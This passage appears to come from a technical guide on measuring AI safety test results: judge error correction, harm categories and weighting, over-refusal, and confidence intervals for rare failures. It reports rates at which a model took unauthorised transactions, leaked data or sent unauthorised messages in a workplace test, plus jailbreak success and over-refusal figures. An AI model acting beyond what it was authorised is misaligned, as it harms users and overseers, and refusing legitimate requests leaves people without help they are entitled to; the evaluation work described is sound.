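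These results may conflict because a judge's accuracy depends on the answers it grades. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested the HarmBench classifier on 596 answers. The classifier caught 97% of the harmful ones, and the published figures imply that it also flagged about 16% of the acceptable ones. In the study by Wan and colleagues, the same classifier caught 56% of the harmful answers and flagged 0.6% of the others. A tester who used either pair of figures to estimate the classifier's errors on the other dataset would be far off.

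### What judge errors do to a pass rate

The effect of a judge's errors depends on two quantities. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of acceptable answers that it wrongly flags. The observed failure rate includes both kinds of flagged answer:

observed rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

Suppose a judge flags 90% of harmful answers and 3% of acceptable ones, and 100 of a system's 10,000 answers are harmful. The judge flags 90 of the harmful answers and 297 of the 9,900 acceptable ones. With 387 answers counted as failures, the reported pass rate is 96.1%, although the true rate is 99%. More than three-quarters of the reported failures are false alarms. If the developer halves the true failure rate to 0.5%, the reported pass rate rises only to 96.6%, and a system with no harmful answers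 would score 97%.

False alarms outnumber misses here because acceptable answers far outnumber harmful ones. As failures become more common, misses make up a larger share of the errors. The two errors cancel out when the true failure rate equals FPR/(FPR + 1 − TPR), which is about 23% for this judge. Below that rate, the judge makes a system look less safe than it is, and above it, the judge makes the system look safer than it is.

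Many judges err towards flagging safe answers as harmful, some of them by design. According to *AILuminate* (2025), MLCommons tuned its benchmark's judges to miss as few harmful answers as possible, because most models it tests rarely produce any. That is sensible for finding failures, but it biases the pass rate downwards. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that process audio, is typical. Its judge missed 3 of 186 harmful answers but wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe ones. In all 43, the model had refused and then added something harmless, such as an explanation of the danger.

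Repeated tries make false alarms a bigger problem when testers count goals, because a single flagged answer makes a goal count as achieved. If the judge wrongly flags 3% of acceptable answers and its errors are independent, an attacker who never obtains anything harmful will appear to achieve 78% of goals within 50 tries. The figure would be lower in practice because real errors tend to cluster on certain prompts. Even so, *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that an attack based on mass repetition looked like the most successful of those compared on one model, but was the least successful once the researchers allowed for false alarms.

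### Correcting the rate

A tester who knows the judge's error rates can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the example, (0.0387 − 0.03)/(0.90 − 0.03) gives 0.01, or 1%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to scientific peer review, where a language model judged whether pairs of criticisms were similar. At that model's TPR of 87.1% and FPR of 3.2%, the correction hardly changed observed rates of around 20%, but it would reduce an observed 5% to about 2%.

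The correction is unreliable when the observed rate is close to the FPR, because the result depends on a small difference between two uncertain numbers. If the FPR in the example were really 2%, the corrected failure rate would be 2.1%, and if it were 4%, the corrected rate would be slightly below zero. A negative rate is impossible, but reporting it as 0% would also be misleading, since the tester has learned only that the judge can't measure failures this rare. The formula also fails when the TPR is close to the FPR. A judge with no category for misinformation may flag harmful and harmless articles about equally often, in which case its verdicts can't be used to estimate the failure rate.

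### Why each system and category needs its own correction

Correcting two systems' results with the same pair of error rates can make the comparison between them less accurate. In the data from Wan and colleagues, OpenAI's moderation service flagged 27% of failures (TPR) and 4.5% of acceptable answers (FPR) overall. Correcting with those rates gives an attack success rate of −4.8% for Llama 2 and 14.0% for Llama 3, compared with 4.2% and 5.0% in the human labels. The uncorrected rates, 3.5% and 7.7%, were much closer. The correction failed because the service wrongly flagged about 2% of Llama 2's acceptable answers but 7% of Llama 3's.

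A judge that is equally accurate on two systems can still distort the comparison between them. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both truly fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The judge's errors are mostly false alarms on one system and mostly misses on the other, so the observed failure rates are 60% and 46%. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of attacks over several messages, found that the choice between two newer judges changed the attack success rate by about 30% on two particular models.

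Researchers disagree about how often testers can reuse a judge's error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the correction remains valid on a different mix of answers if the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is truly right or wrong. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports cases where that condition fails. On biology exam questions, the gap between one judge's TPR and FPR was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. In one comparison, using shared error rates produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. The safety studies above give little reason to expect judges to be more consistent on jailbreaks than on exam answers.

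The same reasoning applies to harm categories. Suppose a system fails on 1% of prompts in each of two categories, and the judge's TPR is 0.90 in both, but its FPR is 1% in the first and 5% in the second. The observed failure rates are 1.9% and 5.9%. Correcting both with the average FPR of 3% gives estimates of −1.3% and 3.3%, a difference that comes entirely from the judge. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) accordingly reports its judge's error rates separately by domain and by model.

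### How many answers people have to label

To estimate the error rates, people label a sample of answers that the judge has also assessed. The sample's own uncertainty carries into the corrected rate. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance, which in terms of failures is

[p(1 − p)/n + t² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ + (1 − t)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀] / (TPR − FPR)²

Here p is the observed failure rate on n test answers, t is the corrected rate, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of labelled harmful and acceptable answers. The first term is the uncertainty from the test itself, and the other two come from the labelled sample. Dividing by (TPR − FPR)² makes all three terms larger when the judge is poor.

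In the running example, with 10,000 test answers, 100 labelled harmful answers and 200 labelled acceptable ones, the corrected failure rate is 1% with a 95% margin of error of about ±2.7 percentage points. Almost all of that margin comes from having only 200 labelled acceptable answers. Labelling more harmful ones would hardly narrow it, because t² is tiny when failures are rare. Narrowing the margin to ±1 point would take about 1,800 labelled acceptable answers for one category and one system, or nearly 29,000 for 16 categories.

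People could get a more precise estimate with the same effort by ignoring the judge. If they labelled 1,800 randomly chosen test answers and counted the harmful ones, the margin would be about ±0.5 points. A judge doesn't always improve on human labels alone, and Lee and colleagues and *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) both work out when it does. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) combines human labels with the judge's verdicts and restricts the judge's error rates to plausible ranges. Grouping answers by the judge's confidence and doing this separately for each group reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative tested. That helps when labels are scarce, but it can't make 200 labels as informative as thousands.

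When failures are rare, the tester can use the judge as a filter instead. In the example, people would reread the 387 flagged answers and confirm 90 of them, which gives a failure rate of 0.9%. This removes the false alarms, so the tester doesn't need to estimate the FPR. The failure rate still leaves out the ten harmful answers that the judge missed, so people should also read a random sample of the 9,613 it passed. A sample of 1,000 would contain about one of the ten. Finding one or none would not give a precise count of the misses, but it would rule out hundreds of them. The tester has to repeat these checks for each new system and whenever the judge changes.

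## Splitting the result by harm category and combining it again

Once the judge is accurate enough to rely on, the tester must decide how to group its verdicts. The fraud test covers one kind of harm, so one rate is enough. A suite that also covers self-harm, hate speech and weapons needs several, because a model can handle one of these well and another badly. Testers usually sort the prompts into harm categories, calculate a pass rate for each, and combine the rates into a total. The total depends on the model's answers, where the testers drew the boundaries between categories, and how much weight they gave each one.

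### Where the categories come from

Testers take their categories from a developer's usage policy, the law, or a published taxonomy that several organisations can share. Anthropic's single-message test covers 16 policy areas. A developer testing whether a model follows its rules will naturally start from those rules, but another developer's rules will differ, so the two sets of category rates may not be comparable.

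For *AIR-BENCH 2024*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024) extracted risks from eight government regulations in the European Union, the United States and China, and from 16 company policies. They arranged these in four levels, from four broad groups down to 314 specific risks. They checked three existing benchmarks against the 45 categories at the third level. The broadest benchmark, which combines eight earlier test sets, covered 71%, and the narrowest covered 26%. None of the three tested automated decisions about people, such as whether someone qualifies for a loan, although regulators in all three jurisdictions mention them. When the team tested this, most of the 22 models made the decision without warning against using it for real.

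Splitting 5,694 prompts across 314 risks leaves about 18 per risk, most of them rewordings of about six originals. That is too few to estimate a precise rate for each risk.

MLCommons, the industry group behind the AILuminate benchmark, chose fewer and broader categories. To make its first list, the group spent ten weeks reviewing more than 25 existing taxonomies and interviewing 12 experts from civil society (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024, *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*). A hazard qualified if the resulting harm was widely recognised as illegal, or if it posed a heightened risk to society or to individuals. The list had 13 categories, and the trial version tested seven of them. Version 1.0, described in *AILuminate*, had 12 categories because MLCommons had merged the elections category into specialised advice.

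| Group | Categories in AILuminate 1.0 |
|---|---|
| Physical hazards | Violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, indiscriminate weapons |
| Non-physical hazards | Nonviolent crimes, hate, privacy, defamation, intellectual property |
| Contextual hazards | Specialised advice (election, financial, health, legal), sexual content |

Testers may leave out a contextual hazard when it doesn't apply. Sexual content, for example, may be wanted in one product and unacceptable in another made for children. Two totals are hard to compare if only one includes that category.

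### Prompts and answers that fit two categories

A request for help with attacking members of a religious minority could count as hate or as violent crime. For their trial version, Vidgen and colleagues wrote rules to settle such cases. Violence against oneself goes under self-harm. A sexual crime against someone under 18 goes under child sexual exploitation, and any other sexual crime goes under sex-related crimes, even if it is violent. Making an indiscriminate weapon goes under weapons, but encouraging someone to use one goes under violent crimes.

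The team also tried to write prompts that fit only one category, so that no failure would count twice. As a result, the suite left out some realistic combinations. The team acknowledged that much of the danger from chemical or biological weapons involves terrorists, but none of its weapons prompts involved them.

Testers can instead give a prompt several labels and count it in every category it fits. They then have to calculate the overall pass rate from the individual prompts rather than from the category rates. Suppose a suite has 100 fraud prompts and 100 cybercrime prompts, and 30 prompts have both labels, so there are 170 in all. If the model fails on ten of the shared prompts and no others, it passes 90% of the prompts in each category but 160 of 170, or 94.1%, over the whole suite.

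An answer can also violate a different category from the one its prompt belongs to. AILuminate 1.0 counts an answer as a violation if it is unacceptable under any of the 12 categories, but records the failure under the prompt's category. *AILuminate* gives the example of a defamation prompt whose answer contains no defamation but helps with a nonviolent crime. The defamation rate therefore measures how often defamation prompts lead to any violation. That is still useful for comparing systems, but a developer who wants to know what to repair should record the answer's category as well as the prompt's. MLCommons lists this as a possible improvement.

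### What merging or splitting a category does

AILuminate's category of nonviolent crimes includes personal, financial, property, drug, weapons and computer crimes. Suppose a system passes 90% of the prompts for each of these six kinds of crime and 99% in each of the other 11 categories. The category average (the plain average of the category rates) is then 98.3% across the 12 categories. If the tester splits nonviolent crimes into six separate categories, making 17 in all, the category average for the same answers is 95.8%. It falls because nonviolent crime's share of the average rises from one-twelfth to more than a third.

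Merging harm categories can hide a weakness in one of them. If a system passes 70% of prompts on financial crime and 98% on each of the other five kinds of harm, with equal numbers of prompts, the merged category has a pass rate of 93.3%. A bank choosing a chatbot would want to see the financial crime rate separately.

No rule sets the right number of categories, but it is sensible to separate two kinds of harm if readers would act differently on their results, as the bank would here. The tester should choose the categories before seeing the results, because splitting the categories in which a model does well raises its average. The tester should also keep the same categories for the next release, because otherwise a change in the total may reflect only the regrouping.

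### How the mix of prompts moves the total

Suppose a suite has 900 easy prompts in one category and 100 hard ones in another, and a model passes 99.9% of the easy prompts and 80% of the hard ones. The pooled average, which weights every prompt equally, is

(900 × 99.9% + 100 × 80%) / 1,000 = 97.9%

The category average is (99.9% + 80%) / 2, or about 90%. A developer could truthfully publish either this or the pooled average. The pooled average is the better estimate if 90% of the requests of interest resemble the easy prompts, but test authors often write more prompts in one category because they are easier to produce.

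Vidgen and colleagues generated their prompts by inserting phrases into templates, and in the hate category they also varied the group under attack. Hate ended up with 27,250 of the 43,090 prompts, or 63%, while suicide and self-harm had 1,810. In the reference rates they published, the models used for comparison gave unsafe answers 1.3% of the time for hate, 3.0% for sex-related crimes and 0.3% for indiscriminate weapons. The overall rate was 1.2%, close to the rate for hate because most of the prompts were about hate.

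Different mixes can even reverse a comparison. Here a developer tests an old model on one suite and a new model on a later one:

| | Easy category | Hard category | Prompts (easy/hard) | Pooled average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 98% | 70% | 900/100 | 95.2% |
| New model | 99% | 80% | 500/500 | 89.5% |

The new model is better in both categories, but its overall pass rate is almost six points lower because half of its prompts were hard, compared with a tenth of the old model's. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The new model would have scored 97.1% on the old mix, and the old model would have scored 84.0% on the new mix. A developer who includes more hard prompts in a later suite for a good reason, such as adding the attacks that worked last time, might therefore seem to have made the model worse.

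A model that is better in every category also has a higher pooled average if both models face the same mix of prompts. The category average also ranks the models correctly in this case, with 84% for the old model and 89.5% for the new one. But when each model is better in one category, which one scores higher overall depends on the weights, even if the prompts are identical. If model A passes 99.5% of easy prompts and 80% of hard ones, and model B passes 98% and 90%, then A scores higher when the easy category has more than about 87% of the weight, and B scores higher when it has less. Publishing the pass rate and number of prompts for each category lets readers apply their own weights.

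In version 1.0 of AILuminate, MLCommons gave each category 1,000 prompts, so the pooled average equals the average of the category results. With equal counts, the templates no longer set the category weights by accident. Equal counts also give sexual content the same weight as indiscriminate weapons, which is a judgement about importance even if nobody intended one.

### How AILuminate turns rates into grades

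A violation rate of 5% means little to a buyer who doesn't know whether other systems do better. MLCommons therefore compares each system with a reference, by dividing the system's violation rate by the reference's:

| Grade | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Violations in no more than 0.1% of answers |
| Very Good | No more than half the reference rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate |
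| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | 3 or more times the reference rate |

MLCommons bases the reference on the two best-scoring systems with fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. It uses the worse of their two rates, both overall and in each category, which guarantees that at least two such systems are rated Good or better.

Because each category has its own reference rate, a system can get a better grade in a category where it fails more often. Suppose the reference violates the standard on 0.4% of weapons prompts and 4% of advice prompts. A system with rates of 1.2% and 2% gets a Poor for weapons and a Very Good for advice. The grades show where a system lags behind comparable systems, but not whether the reference itself is safe enough. Only the Excellent grade has a fixed limit.

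*AILuminate* points out that dividing by the reference rate also removes some of the bias from the judge's false alarms. This holds if the judge raises them about equally often on the reference and the tested system.

The rule for the overall grade has changed more since the trial version than the rules for the category grades. In the trial version, Vidgen and colleagues set the overall grade to the lowest category grade, to avoid overstating a system's safety. Version 1.0 calculates it from all the answers combined. Suppose the reference rate is 1% overall and in every category, and a system violates the standard on two of the 1,000 prompts in each of 11 categories and on 35 of the 1,000 weapons prompts. Its 57 violations in 12,000 answers are a rate of 0.475%, which earns an overall grade of Very Good. Its weapons grade is Poor, so its overall grade would have been Poor too under the earlier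 rule. MLCommons also publishes the category grades, so a buyer who reads beyond the overall grade can find the weakness.

According to MLCommons, the current safety benchmark keeps the 12 categories and the five grades and has public results in English and French. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025) reports that French was added in February 2025. Each test in the benchmark is a single message, and the simulated users know at most a few simple tricks. For determined attackers, MLCommons has drafted a separate jailbreak benchmark with the same categories, which measures how far a system's results fall under attack. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading models were graded Good or Very Good in ordinary use, and that every model tested performed less safely under jailbreaks. A category grade from the main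 benchmark therefore applies only to fairly unsophisticated users.

### What the totals in two system cards hide

The API totals were 94.67% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 96.34% for the older Claude Opus 5. Anthropic attributes most of this 1.67-point gap to one area, illegal substances, with smaller contributions from disordered eating and targeted violence. If so, the lower total doesn't mean that the newer model helps with harmful requests more often in general. If the 16 areas count equally, the two models must be more than 13 points apart on illegal substances for that area to account for more than half of the gap. On child safety, which Anthropic also reports separately, Fable 5.1 passed 99.90% of harmful single-message prompts.

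In most of the failures, the model refused the explicit request and then, while trying to reduce harm, gave related practical detail. In one case it declined to give a dose for an injection but explained how to make injecting safer. Anthropic says that it grades this test conservatively and that many of the failed answers discouraged drug use. Some public health workers would probably approve of such answers, so part of the gap depends on how the policy defines harm. The developer of a tutoring app could reasonably care less about this result than the developer of a health service, but neither could learn of it from the 94.67% figure.

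OpenAI gives a fuller breakdown for a test in which GPT-6 Astra uses workplace software such as email and sales tools. The test measures how often the model causes an outcome that nobody authorised, so lower is better. The second column of figures shows the results with an added policy on when the model should ask for confirmation. This policy is on by default for users.

| Outcome | Without the policy | With the policy |
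|---|---|---|
| Overall | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised external communication | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Service disruption | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Destructive action, security weakening, circumventing restrictions | 0.0% each | 0.0% each |

Without the policy, the overall rate is half the rate for unauthorised transactions, and four of the seven types never occurred. The policy cuts unauthorised transactions by more than a third, though it seems to make little difference overall. It has no visible effect on data exfiltration (the leaking of private data), and the small rise there is probably noise. A company that lets the model make purchases should look at the second row, and one that gives it customer records should look at the third.

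The plain average of the seven rates without the policy is 1.8%, well below the published overall rate of 3.4%. The overall rate must therefore give more weight to the types with high rates, most likely because the suite has more tests of them. The table doesn't include the number of tests of each type, so readers can't reproduce the overall rate or reweight it.

### Why rates under different rubrics can't be ranked

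Anthropic warns against comparing its long-conversation scores across risk areas because each area has its own rubric. Suppose a model gives full help in 5 of 100 conversations about one harm and partial help in another 15, and does the same in 100 conversations about a second harm. If the first rubric counts partial help as a failure and the second doesn't, the model passes 80% in the first area and 95% in the second. A developer that ranked the areas by pass rate would assign its engineers to the first, although the model helps attackers equally in both.

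Using one rubric everywhere wouldn't fully solve the problem, because one area's scenarios may still be harder than another's. It would also create new problems, because a good rubric has to fit the harm. A paragraph of general information may be harmless if it is about tax evasion but dangerous if it is about biological weapons. Zeng and colleagues wrote separate instructions for their judge in each of their 314 categories. The judge's agreement with people, corrected for chance, was 0.86, compared with 0.69 in earlier work that used the same instructions throughout.

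Rubrics can also differ between benchmarks on the same subject. Under AILuminate's standard, an answer with financial or medical advice passes if it includes a suitable disclaimer, whether or not the advice is correct. Under AIR-Bench's general rule, an answer that gives detailed help with a risky activity gets no credit, even with an ethical disclaimer. The same model could therefore have very different pass rates in a category that both benchmarks call "advice".

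Comparing two models within one area avoids these difficulties. In long conversations about child safety through the API, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately throughout in 84% of cases and Opus 5 in 86%, a gap within the margin of error. Both figures come from the same rubric, so readers can compare them with each other, but not with either model's rate for violent extremism. A tester can find a model's weakest area by checking where it lags furthest behind other models on the same prompts, as MLCommons does with its reference system.

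### Four ways to combine the categories

Suppose system A passes 99% of fraud prompts, 98% of self-harm prompts and 90% of weapons prompts, while system B passes 94%, 95% and 96%, respectively. The tester has used comparable rubrics and wants to choose between the two systems.

| Method | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Category average | 95.7% | 95.0% |
| Severity weights of 1, 2 and 5 | 93.1% | 95.5% |
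| Lowest category | 90% | 94% |
| Minimums of 90%, 95% and 99% | Fails on weapons | Fails on weapons |

Severity weights make a failure on weapons count for more than a failure on fraud. But if weapons has five times the weight of fraud, a system can make up for losing one point on weapons by gaining five on fraud, and few people would accept that trade without limit. The weights are also hard to justify. Vidgen and colleagues expected that thresholds would have to differ between hazards, given the extreme risk of some, but found little evidence on where to set them. A tester who uses severity weights should publish them and check whether the ranking stays the same under other reasonable weights.

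Using the lowest category result as the overall result prevents a strong category from hiding a weak one. In the trial of MLCommons' benchmark, five of 13 models received the worst overall grade under this rule, although two of the five had a better grade in at least one category, which the overall grade didn't show. The rule also makes the total depend on one category's rate, so it is sensitive to chance, and the more categories a suite has, the more likely it is that one will have a low rate by chance. The rule doesn't suit raw rates scored under different rubrics, since the lowest rate may come from the strictest rubric.

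With a minimum standard for each category, the tester decides in advance what pass rate is acceptable. Each minimum can reflect the severity of the harm and the strictness of the rubric, and a high pass rate in one category can't make up for a low one in another. In the example, B beats A under two methods, but neither system reaches the 99% required for weapons. This is the best of the four methods for deciding whether to release or buy a system, because that decision depends on whether the system is acceptable rather than on whether it beats another. The method is less useful for tracking progress, since a system that improves from 90% to 98% on weapons still fails.

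Finally, a tester can publish the category rates without a total, as Anthropic does in its charts of long-conversation results. This is the most cautious choice when rubrics differ. Some readers will average the rates anyway, so the warning against averaging needs to appear next to them.

### Is a single number worth having?

Decision-makers often want one answer. *AILuminate* justifies its overall grade by pointing to questions that nontechnical users ask, such as whether to buy a system. A total also draws on more data. With 12 categories of equal size, it includes 12 times as many prompts as any one category, so its margin of error is roughly a third as wide. And if one underlying tendency, such as general caution, drove the results in every category, a total would measure that tendency better than any single category could.

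Some evidence supports a common tendency. Vidgen and colleagues found three models in the worst band in all seven categories. In OpenAI's test of workplace software without the confirmation policy, GPT-6 Astra had the lowest rate of four OpenAI models for every type of outcome. It also did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories of a test with users under 18. Overall refusal rates in AIR-Bench ranged from 15% to 89%. Differences that large probably reflect how much safety training a model received, which would affect most categories at once.

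The common tendency is much less useful for comparing models with similar totals. Zeng and colleagues found that no model, even those with the highest totals, refused consistently across all their categories. Fable 5.1 trailed Opus 5 mostly because of one area. Anthropic found that in long conversations Fable 5.1 did about as well overall as its predecessor, Mythos 5, but worse on surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism. In the workplace test, GPT-5.6 Sol made more unauthorised transactions than the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna but leaked data less often. Buyers choosing between current models usually face small differences like these, where the total is least informative.

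Stanford HAI cites recent studies in which training to improve one aspect of responsible AI, such as safety, fairness or privacy, consistently degraded others. These aspects are broader than harm categories, so the studies don't prove that better answers on fraud lead to worse ones on self-harm, but they are a reason to check whether the pass rates for all categories rise together.

A total might also mostly measure how capable a model is. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability and with the computing power used in training. A developer could then report progress on safety after only building a more capable model. But refusal tests in recent system cards show that a more capable model need not have a higher pass rate. Fable 5.1 outperforms its predecessor Fable 5 on most of Anthropic's capability tests,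 yet its pass rate on harmful single-message prompts through the API fell from 96.94% to 94.67%. GPT-6 Astra improved on both capability and safety. Two releases are too few to establish how closely pass rates follow capability in general.

A total is therefore reasonable as a rough screen, for instance to separate a model that passes 60% of a suite from one that passes 95%. For closer comparisons, evaluators should report the category rates first and include the weights with any total.

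### Reporting over-refusal beside each rate

A model can pass every trial by refusing everything, and no method of combining categories will reveal this. The problem is easy to see in AIR-Bench, whose main measure is the refusal rate, and Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that refusing everything would not be ideal. Vidgen and colleagues included harmless prompts in their suite that could have revealed wrongful refusals, but they lacked the resources to assess the answers.

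*FORTRESS* (2025), by Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, pairs each of 500 adversarial prompts about national security and public safety with a harmless version. Each model therefore gets two scores on the same subjects, one for risk and one for over-refusal, both from 0 to 100, with lower being better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14 for risk and 22 for over-refusal, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66 and 1.4. Claude's risk score was much better, but partly because it also refused more legitimate questions. OpenAI's o1 scored 22 for risk and 5 for over-refusal, so it was slightly less safe than Claude but refused far fewer harmless prompts. All three models are now old, but the pairing works for any model.

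Anthropic also tests harmless prompts in the same 16 areas and seven languages. On claude.ai, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 had nearly the same pass rate on harmful prompts, at 99.54% and 99.53%. Their over-refusal rates were 0.59% and 0.34%, so the newer model refused fewer legitimate requests. Claude Sonnet 5 was worse than both on each measure, with 99.20% and 1.54%. When one model is better on both measures, readers can rank the two without deciding how much a wrongful refusal matters compared with a harmful answer.

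The paired rates also show how much a safeguard increases refusals of harmless prompts. Fable 5.1 fails on about 90% fewer harmful prompts on claude.ai than through the API with no system prompt, but its refusals of harmless prompts rise from none to 3 or 4 per thousand. Most developers would probably accept that increase.

The over-refusal rate needs the same breakdown by category as the pass rate. An over-refusal rate of 0.5% across 16 equal categories could come from a single category in which the model refuses 8% of legitimate requests. If that category were self-harm, the people turned away might include worried parents and nurses. Averaging the over-refusal rate and the pass rate into one score would hide this, and it would give harmful and harmless prompts equal weight even though most products receive far more harmless ones.

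## Stating the uncertainty of each category's rate

Dividing a suite into categories leaves fewer prompts for each rate, so chance affects each rate more. If a chatbot passes all 520 prompts in a suite, its true failure rate on prompts of that kind is very probably below 0.6%. If the suite covers 16 categories with about 32 prompts each, passing them all shows only that the failure rate in any one category is probably below 9%. A tester can quickly calculate both figures before writing any prompts.

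### Intervals for rates close to 0% or 100%

Testers usually express the effect of chance as a 95% confidence interval. This is a range produced by a method that, over many repetitions of the test, would capture the true rate 95% of the time. The most common method takes the observed failure rate p̂ on n prompts, then adds and subtracts

1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

In the fraud test, the chatbot failed on 3 of 20 prompts, so this method gives a range of −0.6% to 30.6% for its failure rate. The lower limit is impossible. The result is worse when there are no failures, because the formula then gives a margin of zero, which would mean that 20 prompts are enough to prove the chatbot never fails.

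This problem is common with safe systems. A model that fails 1% of the time will pass every prompt in 37% of 100-prompt tests, and each of those tests gives an interval from 0% to 0%. The nominal 95% interval then contains the true rate only about 63% of the time. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with true rates spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Few of those rates were extreme, yet the 95% intervals from 100 questions contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

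Two older methods work better. The Wilson interval contains every true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, using the standard error that the true rate would produce. Its limits are

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval uses binomial probabilities directly. Its upper limit is the failure rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing the observed number of failures or fewer, and its lower limit is the rate at which there would be the same chance of seeing that number or more.

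| Failures | Common method | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 20 | −0.6% to 30.6% | 5.2% to 36.0% | 3.2% to 37.9% |
| 0 of 32 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 10.7% | 0% to 10.9% |
| 0 of 520 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0.73% | 0% to 0.71% |

After a clean result (one with no failures), the tester usually cares only about how high the failure rate could be, and can put the whole 5% risk of error on that side. A model with failure rate p passes n independent prompts with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the one-sided upper bound:

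1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

When none of the n prompts in a category produces a failure, the rule of three approximates the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate as 3/n. For 520 prompts, the exact bound is 0.57% and the approximation is 0.58%. For 32 prompts, the figures are 8.9% and 9.4%. A report should state whether its bound is one-sided, since the upper limit of the two-sided 95% interval for 520 prompts is 0.71%.

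Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, and consider the exact interval too wide. Kaur recommends the exact interval. The exact interval is safer when a model passes every prompt, because the Wilson bound can be too low. For 32 prompts with no failures, the one-sided 95% Wilson bound on the failure rate is 7.8%, but a model that fails 8% of the time would pass all 32 about 7% of the time, more than the 5% that a 95% bound allows.

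The Wilson interval suits categories with some failures. With either method, each category needs its own interval, because prompts about fraud and prompts about weapons have different failure rates. To get an upper bound of 0.57% in each of 16 categories, a tester would need 520 prompts per category, or 8,320 in all, with no failures. The intervals don't account for errors in the judge's verdicts, which add to the uncertainty.

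### How much a clean result can prove

Kaur's reply to those who call safety benchmarks nearly worthless rests on a comparison of two possibilities. Suppose a tester thinks a model is equally likely to fail on 1% of a category's prompts, which would be too many, or on 0.5%, which would be acceptable. A model with the 1% rate passes 520 prompts without a failure about 0.5% of the time, and a model with the 0.5% rate does so about 7.4% of the time. A clean result is therefore nearly 14 times as likely from the acceptable model, and it moves the odds from even to nearly 14 to 1 in the model's favour. In general, a clean result multiplies the odds that the model is unacceptable by the likelihood ratio

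[(1 − pᵤ)/(1 − pₛ)]^n

where pᵤ is the unacceptable rate and pₛ the acceptable one. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05% instead, the ratio for 520 prompts is 0.77, and even odds move only to 1.3 to 1. The rarer the harm, the less a clean result means, because even an unacceptable model would probably have passed.

A tester can turn the formula round to find how many prompts would multiply the odds by a chosen factor τ:

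n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − pᵤ)/(1 − pₛ)], or roughly −ln τ / [pᵤ(1 − r)]

Here r is pₛ/pᵤ, which Kaur sets to 0.5. Cutting the odds tenfold (τ = 0.1) at an unacceptable rate of 1% takes 458 prompts. τ should reflect the stakes. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the odds start even, τ should be 0.01. That takes 915 prompts at an unacceptable rate of 1% and 92,097 at 0.01%.

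The same formula gives the lowest unacceptable rate that a test of limited size can address. If a test can include at most N independent prompts, a clean result can't shift the odds by the chosen factor when the unacceptable rate is below about −ln τ / [N(1 − r)]. With 100,000 prompts and a standard as weak as halving the odds, the limit is about 0.0014%, or one failure in 72,000. Kaur argues that for rates below this limit, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence. Kaur doesn't identify any particular harm as falling below the limit, since the true rates for harms such as help with biological weapons are mostly unmeasured.

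The table shows the number of clean, independent prompts that each claim requires.

| Claim | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of unacceptable risk halved | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model this bad would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds cut tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds cut a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

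The second row gives the number of prompts needed to reach a given upper bound. An upper bound of 1% requires 299 prompts with no failures. Kaur examined eight public suites, which have between 250 and 2,100 prompts. Seven are large enough to support a 1% bound, but none is large enough to support a 0.1% bound. If the largest suite were split into 16 equal categories, each would have about 131 prompts, too few to support even the 1% bound.

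Kaur also reports that, for an unacceptable rate of 1%, a clean result on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. Both results count in the model's favour, because a model that fails 1% of the time would average about five failures in 520 prompts. A single failure counts against the model only when the unacceptable rate is below about 0.27%, and it outweighs a clean result only below about 0.13%.

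### Where the argument depends on its assumptions

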